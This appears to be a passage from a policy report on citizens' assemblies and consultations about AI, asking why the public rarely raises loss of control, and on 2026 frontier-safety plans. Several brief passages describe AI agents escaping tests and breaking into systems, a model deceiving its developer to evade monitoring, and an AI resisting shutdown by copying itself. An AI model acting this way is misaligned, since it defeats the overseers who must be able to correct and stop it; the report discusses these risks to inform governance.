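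The preamble is the best evidence that the form of the output made a difference. In it, members did not have to address anyone in particular or say how their wishes could be met, and they asked for limits on AI's autonomy. They asked for nothing similar under the headings for society and policymakers. The same people took part over the same two weekends, so a difference in opinion can't explain this. However, the preamble doesn't describe AI escaping control, and the Belgian panel didn't raise the subject even though it did not have to produce workable recommendations. A less demanding format might have led the assembly to include more about control in its final text, but still not loss of control.

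### What members thought afterwards

At the end, 39 of the 40 members filled in a questionnaire. Out of 11, they gave EPFL 9.8 for neutrality, the Demoscan and University of Geneva team 9.4, and the facilitators 10.1. They also gave 10.1 for respect and 9.7 for the facilitators' ability to take opposing arguments into account. Satisfaction with the final report averaged 10.4, and nobody rated it negatively.

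Members gave high marks for neutrality, which shows that they did not feel pushed. Such ratings are usually weak evidence about omissions, but these members had heard of uncontrollable AI from the questionnaire they had filled in before volunteering. If they resembled the other respondents, about 16 of them had chosen its prevention as a priority. If they had felt that anyone was suppressing the topic, at least a few should have given the organisers or the final report lower marks. The ratings are therefore fairly strong evidence that the topic dropped out of the discussion without a dispute.

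Those members may have believed that the preamble, the audit body or the federal office covered their concern, or they may have forgotten an answer they had ticked weeks earlier. They may instead have changed their minds. On average, members reported viewing AI more favourably than before, and the change was statistically significant. The Belgian panel's views had shifted the same way, but neither panel had a comparison group to show why.

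There is no public evidence that the assembly discussed the danger of uncontrollable AI, which members would have had to do to reflect on it. Nenad Stojanović, a professor at the University of Geneva who co-founded Demoscan, says in the EPFL AI Center's news article that a citizens' assembly turns "intuitive opinion into reflective judgment". If that happened here, members considered the danger and decided that other matters deserved their time more. That would be a respectable reason for leaving it out, though uncomfortable for people who think governments should make it a priority.

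Salathé hopes to extend the process to the whole of Switzerland. A national assembly would be a chance to find out, if its organisers showed members the survey results on the first morning and published every issue that members dropped and why. Its members would also know about the break-ins of summer 2026, which happened eight months after the Lausanne assembly ended.

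## California's statewide consultation on AI and work (2026)

In May 2026 the government of California asked its residents how AI affects their work, a narrower question than the Swiss assembly's, whose members could bring up anything about AI. The most popular demands in California still concerned the accountability of AI companies, the resources AI uses, and rules for using it safely. If the question explained why loss of control is missing from citizens' proposals, Californians should have answered about work.

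### Who took part

California's Office of Data and Innovation runs Engaged California, an online consultation programme. In its first two rounds, people affected by the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 discussed rebuilding, and state employees suggested ways to make government more efficient. The third round was the first open to every resident. *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (Governor of California, 2026) announced it on 7 May.

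People first filled in a ten-minute questionnaire, which closed on 2 July, before news broke of that summer's AI break-ins. Small groups then discussed AI and work on Zoom. According to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you*, the plan was to choose group members by lottery from respondents who volunteered, and to take the discussion topics from the questionnaire answers.

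Governor Gavin Newsom announced the resulting report on 13 October. Engaged California's *What we heard* lists over 2,700 participants and mentions both surveys and live discussions, so the report appears to cover both phases. The participants were about one in 14,000 residents, and less than twice as many as took part in the round for state employees (more than 1,450).

The participants were not a random sample. Even those chosen by lottery had heard of the questionnaire, filled it in and offered to do more. The state wanted the small groups to reflect California's workforce, but it could choose members only from these volunteers.

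The state should be able to tell how far the participants differed from the population. Route Fifty's *California’s ‘digital democracy’ initiative invites residents to help shape AI policy* (2026) reports that the questionnaire asked for age, gender, race and ethnicity. But the results page gives no demographic figures and mentions only an effort to hear from diverse groups across the state. AB 2103, a bill the California Legislature considered in 2026, would put the programme into law and require the state to report participants' demographics for every round.

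Those figures would help interpret the results. TechEquity's *2025 California AI Compass* (2025), a study of Californians' attitudes, found that gender was the strongest predictor of whether someone was excited or concerned about AI, with women more concerned. If the consultation attracted mostly men, as open calls tend to, it probably understated concern about AI in general.

In a group this large, chance is a poor explanation for any failure to mention loss of control. If 2% of people rank it as their biggest worry, as in the hypothetical population used earlier, we would expect about 54 of the 2,700 participants to do so. Some almost certainly would, but 54 comments would be far too few to make it a leading theme.

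### A question about work

According to Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement*, the questionnaire had three main questions: how AI had affected the participant's job and workplace, how the participant expected it to affect the economy, and what the government should do "about these impacts".

Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026), the page inviting people to take part, listed five concerns. Three were whether AI would displace educated workers, eliminate entry-level jobs or widen the wage gap. The other two were whether people could trust work done by AI, and "ethics and privacy". These examples probably influenced answers as seed statements do, by showing people what kind of comment the state expected.

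The title may have mattered even more, because it affected who took part. Someone whose employer has just introduced a scheduling program has much more reason to open a questionnaire called "Impact of AI on work" than someone worried about AI that nobody can switch off.

### Three themes that went beyond work

*Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), a news item based on the governor's announcement, gives the three themes with the strongest support:

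1. Hold AI companies accountable for harm they cause.
2. Protect people and the environment from AI's demand for resources.
3. Set rules for where and how AI can be used safely.

Job losses are not among these, and none is specifically about work, although Californians were still worried about jobs. In DHM Research's *Californians Are Using AI at Work, But Still Doubt Its Payoff* (2026), an April poll, most people expected AI to reduce the number of good jobs and widen inequality.

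Participants may have stayed closer to the question than the themes suggest. A nurse who wants rules for safe use may be thinking of software on the ward, and a warehouse worker who wants companies held accountable may be thinking of the firm that sold the scheduling program. Data centres have little to do with most people's jobs, but they affect electricity prices, so they are relevant to the second question, which was about the economy.

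The state may also have widened the subject. It invited people to talk about work, but the results page describes their contributions as views on how AI should be "built, used, and governed". The change could have come from the participants, the small-group facilitators, or the officials who wrote the report.

Even so, people evidently did not keep to the subject of jobs. The earlier cases suggest that the question's scope explains only part of the silence on loss of control. The Belgian organisers asked about the risks of AI in general, and the second French consultation asked how to limit the risks, yet neither published result mentions AI that escapes control.

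A question seems to give people a starting point. People asked about their jobs can easily move on to their electricity bills or to whether companies should be held responsible for their mistakes, because they have experience of both. Few people's experience of work leads them to think of AI that resists shutdown. The Californian results fit the availability heuristic better than they fit the idea that people answer only what they are asked.

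### Which control Californians asked for

The governor's announcement quotes or paraphrases three participants. One wanted transparency about data centres. Another suggested testing models for bias before release. A third wanted the government to make AI companies "open up their black box" and to support more peer-reviewed studies.

A test for bias checks whether a model treats groups of people differently, not whether anyone can stop it, although testing before release is also a common proposal for preventing loss of control. Opening the black box is more relevant to loss of control, since outsiders who could examine a model might notice signs that it was evading its developer. But the participant may equally have wanted to know why a program rejects job applicants.

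The three themes are just as hard to assign to one sense of control. Rules on where AI may be used could protect human oversight by keeping AI out of decisions that a person should make. They could also protect people's control over their own lives, for example by letting them refuse to use AI at work, or reduce the risk of losing control of AI, for example by keeping AI agents away from power stations. Accountability for harm applies to all three senses, but it works best when there are survivors to pay and receive compensation.

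The announcement doesn't mention shutdown, catastrophic harm or AI that escapes control. This is weak evidence about what 2,700 people wrote, because an announcement of a few paragraphs has room only for the most popular themes. In France, loss of control appeared in the summary of a popular idea but not in its title.

The way officials sorted the comments could also have hidden concerns about losing control of AI. They used a large language model to find themes and put comments into categories. In the previous round, researchers drew up the categories first and AI then applied them, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI*. If they did the same for the consultation on work, a comment about AI that nobody can stop might have ended up under safe use, along with comments about chatbots and medical software.

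In the previous round, the office also chose not to rank the themes, because the data did not support a ranking. The announcement of the new report does not explain how the state measured "the strongest support", so the order of the three themes deserves little weight.

According to Government Technology, the office publishes raw data for independent analysis, so researchers could count how many participants raised loss of control. They could search the comments for phrases such as "shut down" and "out of control" in an afternoon, but they would then have to read the matches. A worker who writes that AI is "out of control" may be complaining about how much of it the company has bought.

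### What Californians say in surveys

In June and July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment's California office, which helped develop Engaged California, surveyed 1,601 California adults about AI. Their leading concerns were privacy, spam, misinformation and cybersecurity. But majorities also wanted safety to come before innovation, and wanted the government to make companies test their most advanced systems and explain in detail how they would prevent harm.

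Here the interviewer suggested testing. The consultation asked people to come up with measures themselves, and the best-known comment on testing was about bias.

TechEquity's spring 2025 study suggests why accountability did so well. It included a survey of 1,400 Californians and, according to *California AI Compass*, two focus groups of ten people. MacArthur Foundation's *People in California Want Strong Laws Governing AI* reports that 59% of respondents were concerned that AI would benefit only wealthy corporations, and 70% wanted strong laws to make AI fair. Many thought the government listened only to industry. One focus group participant complained that companies were "ramming things through fast".

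These people worried about companies and lobbyists controlling both AI and the politicians who should regulate it. This differs from all three senses of control used here.

The worry is indirectly relevant to loss of control, because a government that gives in to lobbyists is less likely to make companies contain dangerous systems. It also gives people a reason to distrust AI companies' warnings about loss of control.

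Human oversight comes up more directly when researchers ask about work. Route Fifty describes a survey by the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, in which focus group participants worried about "decisions made without human involvement". Workers can easily picture a program that sets shifts or fires someone without a manager's approval.

### The law on catastrophic risk

California already had a law on loss of control when it consulted its residents. Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

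These larger companies must publish, and follow, a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars' worth of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing at least one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
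- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The last of these is close to loss of control as defined here, except that SB 53's definition does not depend on whether people could regain control. It would include a model that escaped for a day and caused two billion dollars of damage, but not one that escaped permanently and did no harm.

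Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These include death or injury caused by losing control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, unless this happens in a test meant to provoke it. Members of the public can report incidents too. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation.

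SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they do. It doesn't make them pay the victims of an accident or give the state power to switch off a model. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, had earlier proposed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for some harms and required them to be able to shut down their models, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Accountability for harm, the demand that came first in the 2026 consultation, resembles a part of SB 1047 that SB 53 left out.

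Three organisations sponsored SB 53: Encode, which began as a youth movement on AI policy; the Secure AI Project, which works on severe risks from AI; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns mainly on incomes and corporate power. Anthropic also supported it. The state relied on academic experts too. CalMatters reported that Newsom formed a group of them when he vetoed the earlier bill. He later thanked them for their final report, which SB 53 largely followed (Governor of California, 2025).

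### Two routes to AI policy

The state continued to handle public consultation and frontier safety separately in 2026:

| Date | Work and public consultation | Frontier safety |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| June 2025 | | Experts publish their final report |
| September 2025 | | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 7 May 2026 | Questionnaire opens | |
| 21 May 2026 | Newsom orders agencies to prepare for disruption to jobs | |
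| 30 September 2026 | Newsom signs laws on AI at work | |
| 13 October 2026 | Newsom announces the report on the consultation | |
| 18 November 2026 | | State recommends shutdown powers |

Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that the laws of 30 September limit how employers can use AI to dismiss, overrule or watch workers. Labor had pressed for these laws, which deal with human oversight in the workplace. Newsom signed them two weeks before he announced what residents had said about AI and work, so the published report is unlikely to have led to them. The consultation could still have had some influence, since officials had the comments from the questionnaire by early July.

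The November recommendations go well beyond SB 53. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment. Under the proposals, the state could order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The announcement cites that year's AI break-ins and warns of "a loss of human visibility into and control of" AI development.

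The Government Operations Agency, which had helped lead the public consultation, developed these recommendations. It consulted four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The agency's secretary, Nick Maduros, said in May that more engagement would make Californians "better able" to confront their challenges. In November he said that recent events had made more oversight urgent.

The three leaders of the expert group behind SB 53 came from Stanford University, the University of California, Berkeley, and the Carnegie Endowment, and all three institutions also advised on or helped to develop Engaged California. Departments of a large university may have little to do with each other, so the overlap shows only that contact was possible. But it makes distance between organisations a weaker explanation in California than in Britain.

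A simpler explanation is that Newsom asked experts about catastrophic risk and residents about jobs. On 21 May he ordered agencies to take account of the consultation's findings where practicable, but the order was about disruption to the workforce. A resident who wrote about AI that nobody can stop would therefore have been advising officials who were preparing for unemployment. Residents could still raise other subjects, but the consultation's question helped determine which officials would read their answers and what they could use them for.

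## What happens when catastrophic risk is put on the agenda

California asked its residents about work and its experts about catastrophe. If citizens rarely raise loss of control because of the question they are asked and the speakers they hear, then people who do hear the case for worrying about it should respond to it. They might come to believe in the danger, give it priority over other concerns, or propose a way to prevent it. A person can do one of these without the others. In the poll that Jain describes, nearly all the American voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction left it off their list of top issues.

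### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public lecture at Harvard University on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superhuman AI. Its co-author Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that models trained on human writing may interpret human values better than earlier kinds of AI did. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

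Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the audience's anonymous answers from before and after the event, and could match both sets for 89 people. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and said how confident they were. They also said whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

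The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. This makes the change look bigger than it was, because the median can only jump from one range to the next. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 gave a higher estimate after the event, 6 gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one.

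People who knew little about the subject moved most:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing about the arguments before. The expert row covers only two people who changed their minds, so it is weak evidence about experts. The first row is more relevant to citizens' assemblies, since people chosen by lot probably resemble newcomers more than experts. But participants rated their earlier familiarity only after the event. Someone whose estimate had just risen may have concluded that they hadn't known much before, which would exaggerate the pattern.

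Support for making the risk a global priority rose less, because it was already high. The share who agreed went from 93% to 96%, and the share who agreed strongly went from 73% to 85%. Participants didn't have to rank the risk against anything else, and nobody asked them what governments should do about it.

### What the Harvard survey cannot show

The audience was unusual even before Soares spoke. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement about global priorities, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. People who attend an evening talk on human extinction probably find the subject more plausible, or at least more interesting, than people who don't.

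Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move up at the observed rate than if they were equally likely to move up or down. That practically rules out chance, but not social pressure. Participants saw the same question again just after hearing a speaker argue that the risk was high. Kestin and Soares had also been on stage, although the anonymous format should have reduced the pressure to please them.

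Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If 24 of them had become less worried and the other 16 hadn't changed their minds, those who became less worried would outnumber those who became more worried. That is a large assumption, since only 6 of the 89 people who answered both surveys became less worried, but people who found the talk unconvincing may have been less willing to fill in a second survey.

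A control group would have made the evidence stronger. The organisers could, for example, have drawn lots among people who wanted to attend, sent half to a talk on another subject, and given both halves the same two surveys, though the result would still have applied only to people who wanted to attend. The survey is fairly good evidence that interested newcomers can come to take the risk more seriously within an hour, but it provides no evidence about what they would propose.

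### The AI Risk Inquiry

Project Save the World, a group that holds discussions on serious global issues, asked people for proposals. Its AI Risk Inquiry met weekly for five weeks, starting in late October 2025. At home, members read articles and watched videos by AI experts, which they then discussed online.

According to Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which contains a transcript of the final session, 15 people paid to register and eight of them took part in that session. The magazine calls the group diverse, which was true of their nationalities. But the organisers could not choose participants by lot, and people who pay to study AI risk for five weeks are even less typical of the public than the Harvard audience. The eight included the founder of a climate organisation, a scholar who studies violent video games, and an engineer who has walked across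 51 countries to promote peace.

The moderator, Metta Spencer, first asked whether AI posed a serious threat to humanity beyond the existing problems of the internet. Everyone agreed that it could pose one, although two members thought the danger depended on how people designed and used AI and who controlled it. One said that even a risk of 2% or 5% would be unacceptable.

Later, Spencer asked about AI agents making irreversible decisions against human interests, which she called "the biggest Biggie of all". She explained the argument that a machine built to accomplish any task has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't finish the task once it is off. It might therefore copy itself to other machines or deceive the people in charge. One member called the problem "maybe the most significant issue related to AI" and wanted rules to restrict what AI agents can do on their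 own. Another wanted people to be able to update an AI system or "kill" it.

This is loss of control in the sense used here, and it did get into the recommendations. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World’s “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026) lists nine:

1. Energy and natural resources
2. Unemployment
3. Decentralised governance
4. Deceptive content
5. Open weights (whether developers should publish their models' weights)
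6. AI agency and human safety
7. International regulation
8. Representative governance by humankind
9. Funding and procedural fairness

The sixth recommendation is for AI that defers to human preferences, keeps learning what they are, and avoids irreversible actions that would limit people's later choices. The seventh is for international "red lines", with monitoring and penalties.

### Why energy and unemployment came first

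Nothing in the document suggests that the members ranked the nine recommendations by importance. Their recommendation on unemployment is a single sentence, in which they ask governments to deal with the problem as it arises, while their recommendation on AI agency is the longest.

The order of the recommendations mostly follows the agenda of the final session. After two general questions, one about keeping AI from getting out of control, Spencer asked about unemployment, the power of AI companies, deepfakes and AI agents, in that order. Energy wasn't on the agenda, but Rose Dyson, the video game scholar, brought it up while the group was discussing loss of control, pointing out that data centres were taking water and energy that people need. Spencer replied that the topic should have come up at the beginning, with the economic questions. The committee that wrote the recommendations afterwards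 probably put energy where Spencer had said it belonged.

So the sixth place is weak evidence that members cared less about loss of control than about electricity. But the exchange shows how easily people move from discussing a remote danger to discussing a nearby one. Dyson said that everyone should be "very worried" about machines escaping human control, then turned to data centres in the next sentence.

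The members were more reluctant about a pause in AI development, the remedy that many people who fear extinction want most. Spencer had left it out of the prepared questions because she thought many of its supporters had given up hope, but she raised it during the discussion. Dyson didn't think the group's recommendations could work without a pause. Others objected that "bad guys" would carry on in secret, that Chinese companies wouldn't stop, or that nobody could detect AI development as easily as nuclear weapons. One member proposed detecting large data centres from space by their heat. In the end, the group wrote that a pause would be ideal but was unrealistic.

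The inquiry shows that lay people can turn a fear of losing control of AI into proposals if the question names it and they have several weeks. It can't show how often a less committed group would do the same. Spencer, the moderator, also had a good deal of influence. Spencer suggested a permanent global citizens' assembly, while admitting that a moderator should not make such a suggestion, and the last two recommendations are about creating one.

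### Better samples and narrower questions

Stanford University organised two deliberations in late 2025 that had much better designs, but neither was about AI that people can't stop. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one held in October with 202 participants from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado. The organisers compared the participants' answers with those of control groups, which neither Kestin and Soares nor the Belgian organisers could do. But the deliberation was about a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people.

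In November, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents. This subject is closer to loss of control, since agents act without step-by-step instructions. Participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medicine and finance. They were open to these uses if there were safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it, a form of human oversight that works only as long as the agent requests approval.

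### Who makes the argument

Assembly organisers decide whether members hear about loss of control, from whom, and with what examples. Some evidence on these choices comes from the American research firm Engagious, which ran "dial tests" of messages in July and August 2026 with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants in these tests turn a dial as they listen to show how they react to each part of a message.

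Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in the first round of tests, the case for catastrophic risk relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found the case fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Catastrophe now seemed plausible to participants who might otherwise have called it fearmongering, and many were "horrified". Most had not heard of the break-in, though it had happened weeks earlier. This may help explain why the polls showed no clear jump in worry after that summer's incidents.

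The comparison has obvious weaknesses. Engagious doesn't give the number of participants or say who paid for the research, and it did not assign people to the two versions at random. It also changed other parts of the script. For example, the second version admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made listeners less suspicious. Still, it makes sense that a documented event persuades people who distrust the executives. The assemblies in Belgium and Switzerland met before any such event had happened.

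Counterarguments can have a strong effect too. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes small, informal surveys in which Americans read arguments that AI is dangerous. The organisers found the results confusing and ran four versions. According to a reader's comment on the AI Impacts blog, adding counterarguments reversed the direction of the effect. The reader suggested following each counterargument with a response. Something similar happened at Harvard, where Soares could answer Kestin's objections and the audience's estimates went up.

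This matters for assemblies because their organisers are supposed to present more than one view. If one speaker warns about loss of control and the next dismisses the risk, members might end up less worried than if they had heard neither. It would then be hard to tell whether they had weighed the arguments or simply believed the last speaker.

### Concern that does not lead to action

In March 2026, the campaign research group Social Change Lab ran a randomised study comparing different harms from AI. It measured the willingness to act of 3,467 British adults after they had read about a harm. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that environmental harms scored highest, at 100, and human extinction lowest, at 14. Job loss scored 58 and damage to relationships 38.

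The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the researchers scaled the others relative to it. If so, extinction's score of 14 isn't the percentage of readers it moved. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but the post doesn't give a separate figure for those who had read about extinction.

Extinction also came last in the American message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, which had no environmental theme. Both studies therefore suggest that talking about extinction is a poor way to get people to act, at least compared with other subjects. In the British study, anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and it's easier to be angry with a company that is building a data centre next to your village than about something nobody has done yet.

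People may see a threat without wanting to act on it. Transformer reports that in research by the same organisation, autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. If this was the same study, a different harm was the most effective at moving people to act.

### Do people turn away from the risk?

A rival explanation is that people already know about catastrophic risk but avoid discussing it because it seems remote or beyond their influence. In a related argument, Lahlou (2025) claims in *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* that too much information and anxiety about jobs overload people and institutions, leaving them less able to deal with long-term dangers from AI. This is plausible, but Lahlou doesn't measure the effect, and overloaded people aren't necessarily avoiding the subject.

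Trippenbach and colleagues make a stronger claim. They suggest that because people avoid reminders of death, much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with it". The Harvard newcomers are evidence against this. They spent an hour on the death of everyone on Earth, and none of the 15 lowered their estimate. They had chosen to come, but the focus groups in the second Engagious round also engaged with the subject, as did the People's Panel in London, which asked to hear more about preventing mass destruction.

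Trends in concern could help settle the question, but the published figures conflict. According to the LessWrong post, the Seismic Foundation found that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, describe it as steady at around 60%. The figures may come from different survey questions. Until someone explains the difference, the apparent fall is poor evidence that people are turning away from the issue.

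Remoteness may also matter less than vagueness. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study in which people read several stories about harm from AI. The most compelling story, about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed, was the only hypothetical one. The others came from news reports. The story is about misuse rather than loss of control, but the result suggests that people can be moved by something that hasn't happened if they can picture the victim.

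Others know about the risk but think something else matters more. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined the 26% of Americans who, in 2023, disagreed that extinction from AI should be a global priority. The most common reason, which 36% of them mentioned, was that other priorities were more important, particularly climate change. These people had considered the question and answered it, so it would be unfair to call this avoidance.

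Some people who organise deliberations expect fear to put the public off. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore, a political theorist and prominent designer of citizens' assemblies, calls "doomism" a terrible organising principle. She thinks people respond to a positive story they have helped to write. Engagious found that an optimistic script about AI did badly because participants did not believe its promises on health, food and the economy. But they had no part in writing that script, so Landemore could still be right. She wants to ask people around the world several questions, including what AI should never be allowed to do, and participants could easily raise loss of control in response.

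On balance, the rival explanation accounts better for the low priority people give the risk than for whether they believe in it. Many people will accept that the danger is real when somebody explains it, and then go back to worrying about their jobs or the climate. People also seem to feel hopeless about particular remedies rather than about all of them. The AI Risk Inquiry, for example, gave up on a pause but still recommended red lines and safer design.

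### Support without belief

People will also support measures against a danger they don't believe in. In the first Engagious round, participants backed six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, a duty to report incidents, and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but were more receptive to specific rules.

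A larger poll supports this. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that 86% of 1,007 likely American voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Actual support may be lower, because the institute campaigns for regulation and few people would object to an off switch when nobody mentions the drawbacks.

The institute also asked people to choose between approaches. They preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 13%, but preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 20%. Support for a ban therefore depends heavily on the alternative. An assembly that considers a ban alongside strict standards will probably choose the standards, and its report may not show that most members would have preferred a ban to no regulation.

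Assembly members can recommend measures against loss of control without agreeing that extinction is likely. A member who puts the chance at 1% can still vote for an off switch. But somebody has to propose one first, and in Engagious' groups and the institute's poll, the researchers did. Giving members a list of measures makes such a vote possible, but also makes it harder for organisers to claim that the idea came from the public.

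### How to test the explanations properly

*Deliberative Polling*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests holding a deliberative poll on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). The poll would measure changes in participants' beliefs and priorities, but a questionnaire written in advance can't show what they would propose without prompting.

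A randomised design could help show whether the choice of speakers affects what people recommend. Organisers could draw 200 people by lot and divide them at random into 20 groups of ten. All the groups would get the same broad question about AI, but only ten of the groups would hear a speaker on loss of control and a critic's reply. In the hypothetical population used earlier, where 2% rank loss of control as their biggest worry, a group of ten has about an 18% chance of including such a person. About two of the ten groups without the speaker might therefore propose something on it. If eight of the other ten did, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the choice of speakers would clearly matter. If only two or three did, and their questionnaires showed that members now believed in the danger, it would be much more reasonable to conclude that people had understood the risk but preferred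 to make recommendations about something else.

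## Who speaks for the public when frontier safety policy is made

In the second half of 2026, governments, AI companies and their employees proposed several plans to make frontier AI safer, while news outlets widely reported on AI agents that had broken out of their tests. None of the published accounts of these plans mentions a citizens' assembly or any other public deliberation.

### The plans of 2026

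| Plan | Date | Who took part | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter | 28 July | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies | US support for international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September | President Trump and six companies | Voluntary internal controls and outside audits |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 9 November | Six governments and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents |
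| Dario Amodei's plan for legislation | November | The head of Anthropic | Legal duties for frontier companies |

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies that signed the accord promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's findings. Some were already doing part of this. The accord's name includes "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open whether the steps will become law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as industry self-regulation in response to a run of alarming safety failures.

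France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits.

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, named loss of control among the risks of AI and called on companies to improve their models more slowly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic was winning the race whose speed Amodei wanted to influence, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed mandatory risk assessments, evaluators inside the companies, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger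 model helps to build the next one. He opposes a general pause. His plan partly meets Karpf's objection because it would give governments the final say on risky training, but a company still wrote the first draft.

Austin (2026) complains in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a handful of executives and officials are making frontier safety policy in private meetings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also building a body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate testing and incident reports. They modelled it on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Unlike that organisation, which a federal agency supervises, the AI companies' body would have no supervisor.

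Austin points out that nobody elected Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. But voters did elect Trump, and the governments that signed the Paris Call have some claim to speak for their citizens. A fairer criticism is that elected leaders took part in some of these plans without finding out what their voters would accept.

### Rules that already cover loss of control

Lawmakers and officials had begun to address the risk of losing control of AI before 2026. Besides California's SB 53, Stix and colleagues list the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which includes loss of control among the systemic risks companies must assess and mitigate. They also list a bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is. Some companies promise in their own safety policies to test for abilities that could undermine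 human control.

The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026, the Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

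The senators define loss of control much more broadly than this report does, including an AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond the scope its designers intended. Read literally, their definition would cover minor failures, such as a chatbot writing five paragraphs when asked for one.

Stix and colleagues note that the EU code's definition came out of a large stakeholder consultation. Participation was wider than at a White House lunch, but stakeholders are mostly organisations and specialists who already follow the subject. A resident chosen by lot would have had no reason to know about the consultation.

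### What could make such rules legitimate

Legitimacy gives people reason to accept a decision as rightfully made, even if they disagree with it. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from people having a say, from output legitimacy, which comes from the decision working well for them. Another political scientist, Vivien Schmidt, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how openly and fairly officials reach the decision.

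Public trust in most safety rules depends largely on their results. Few passengers have any say in how often mechanics inspect aircraft, but they can see that planes rarely crash. Rules against losing control of AI can't easily earn trust this way. If they work, nothing happens, which is also what people would see if the danger had never existed. Nobody will be able to correct the rules if they fail badly enough. People therefore have to judge them largely by who had a say and how openly officials made the decision.

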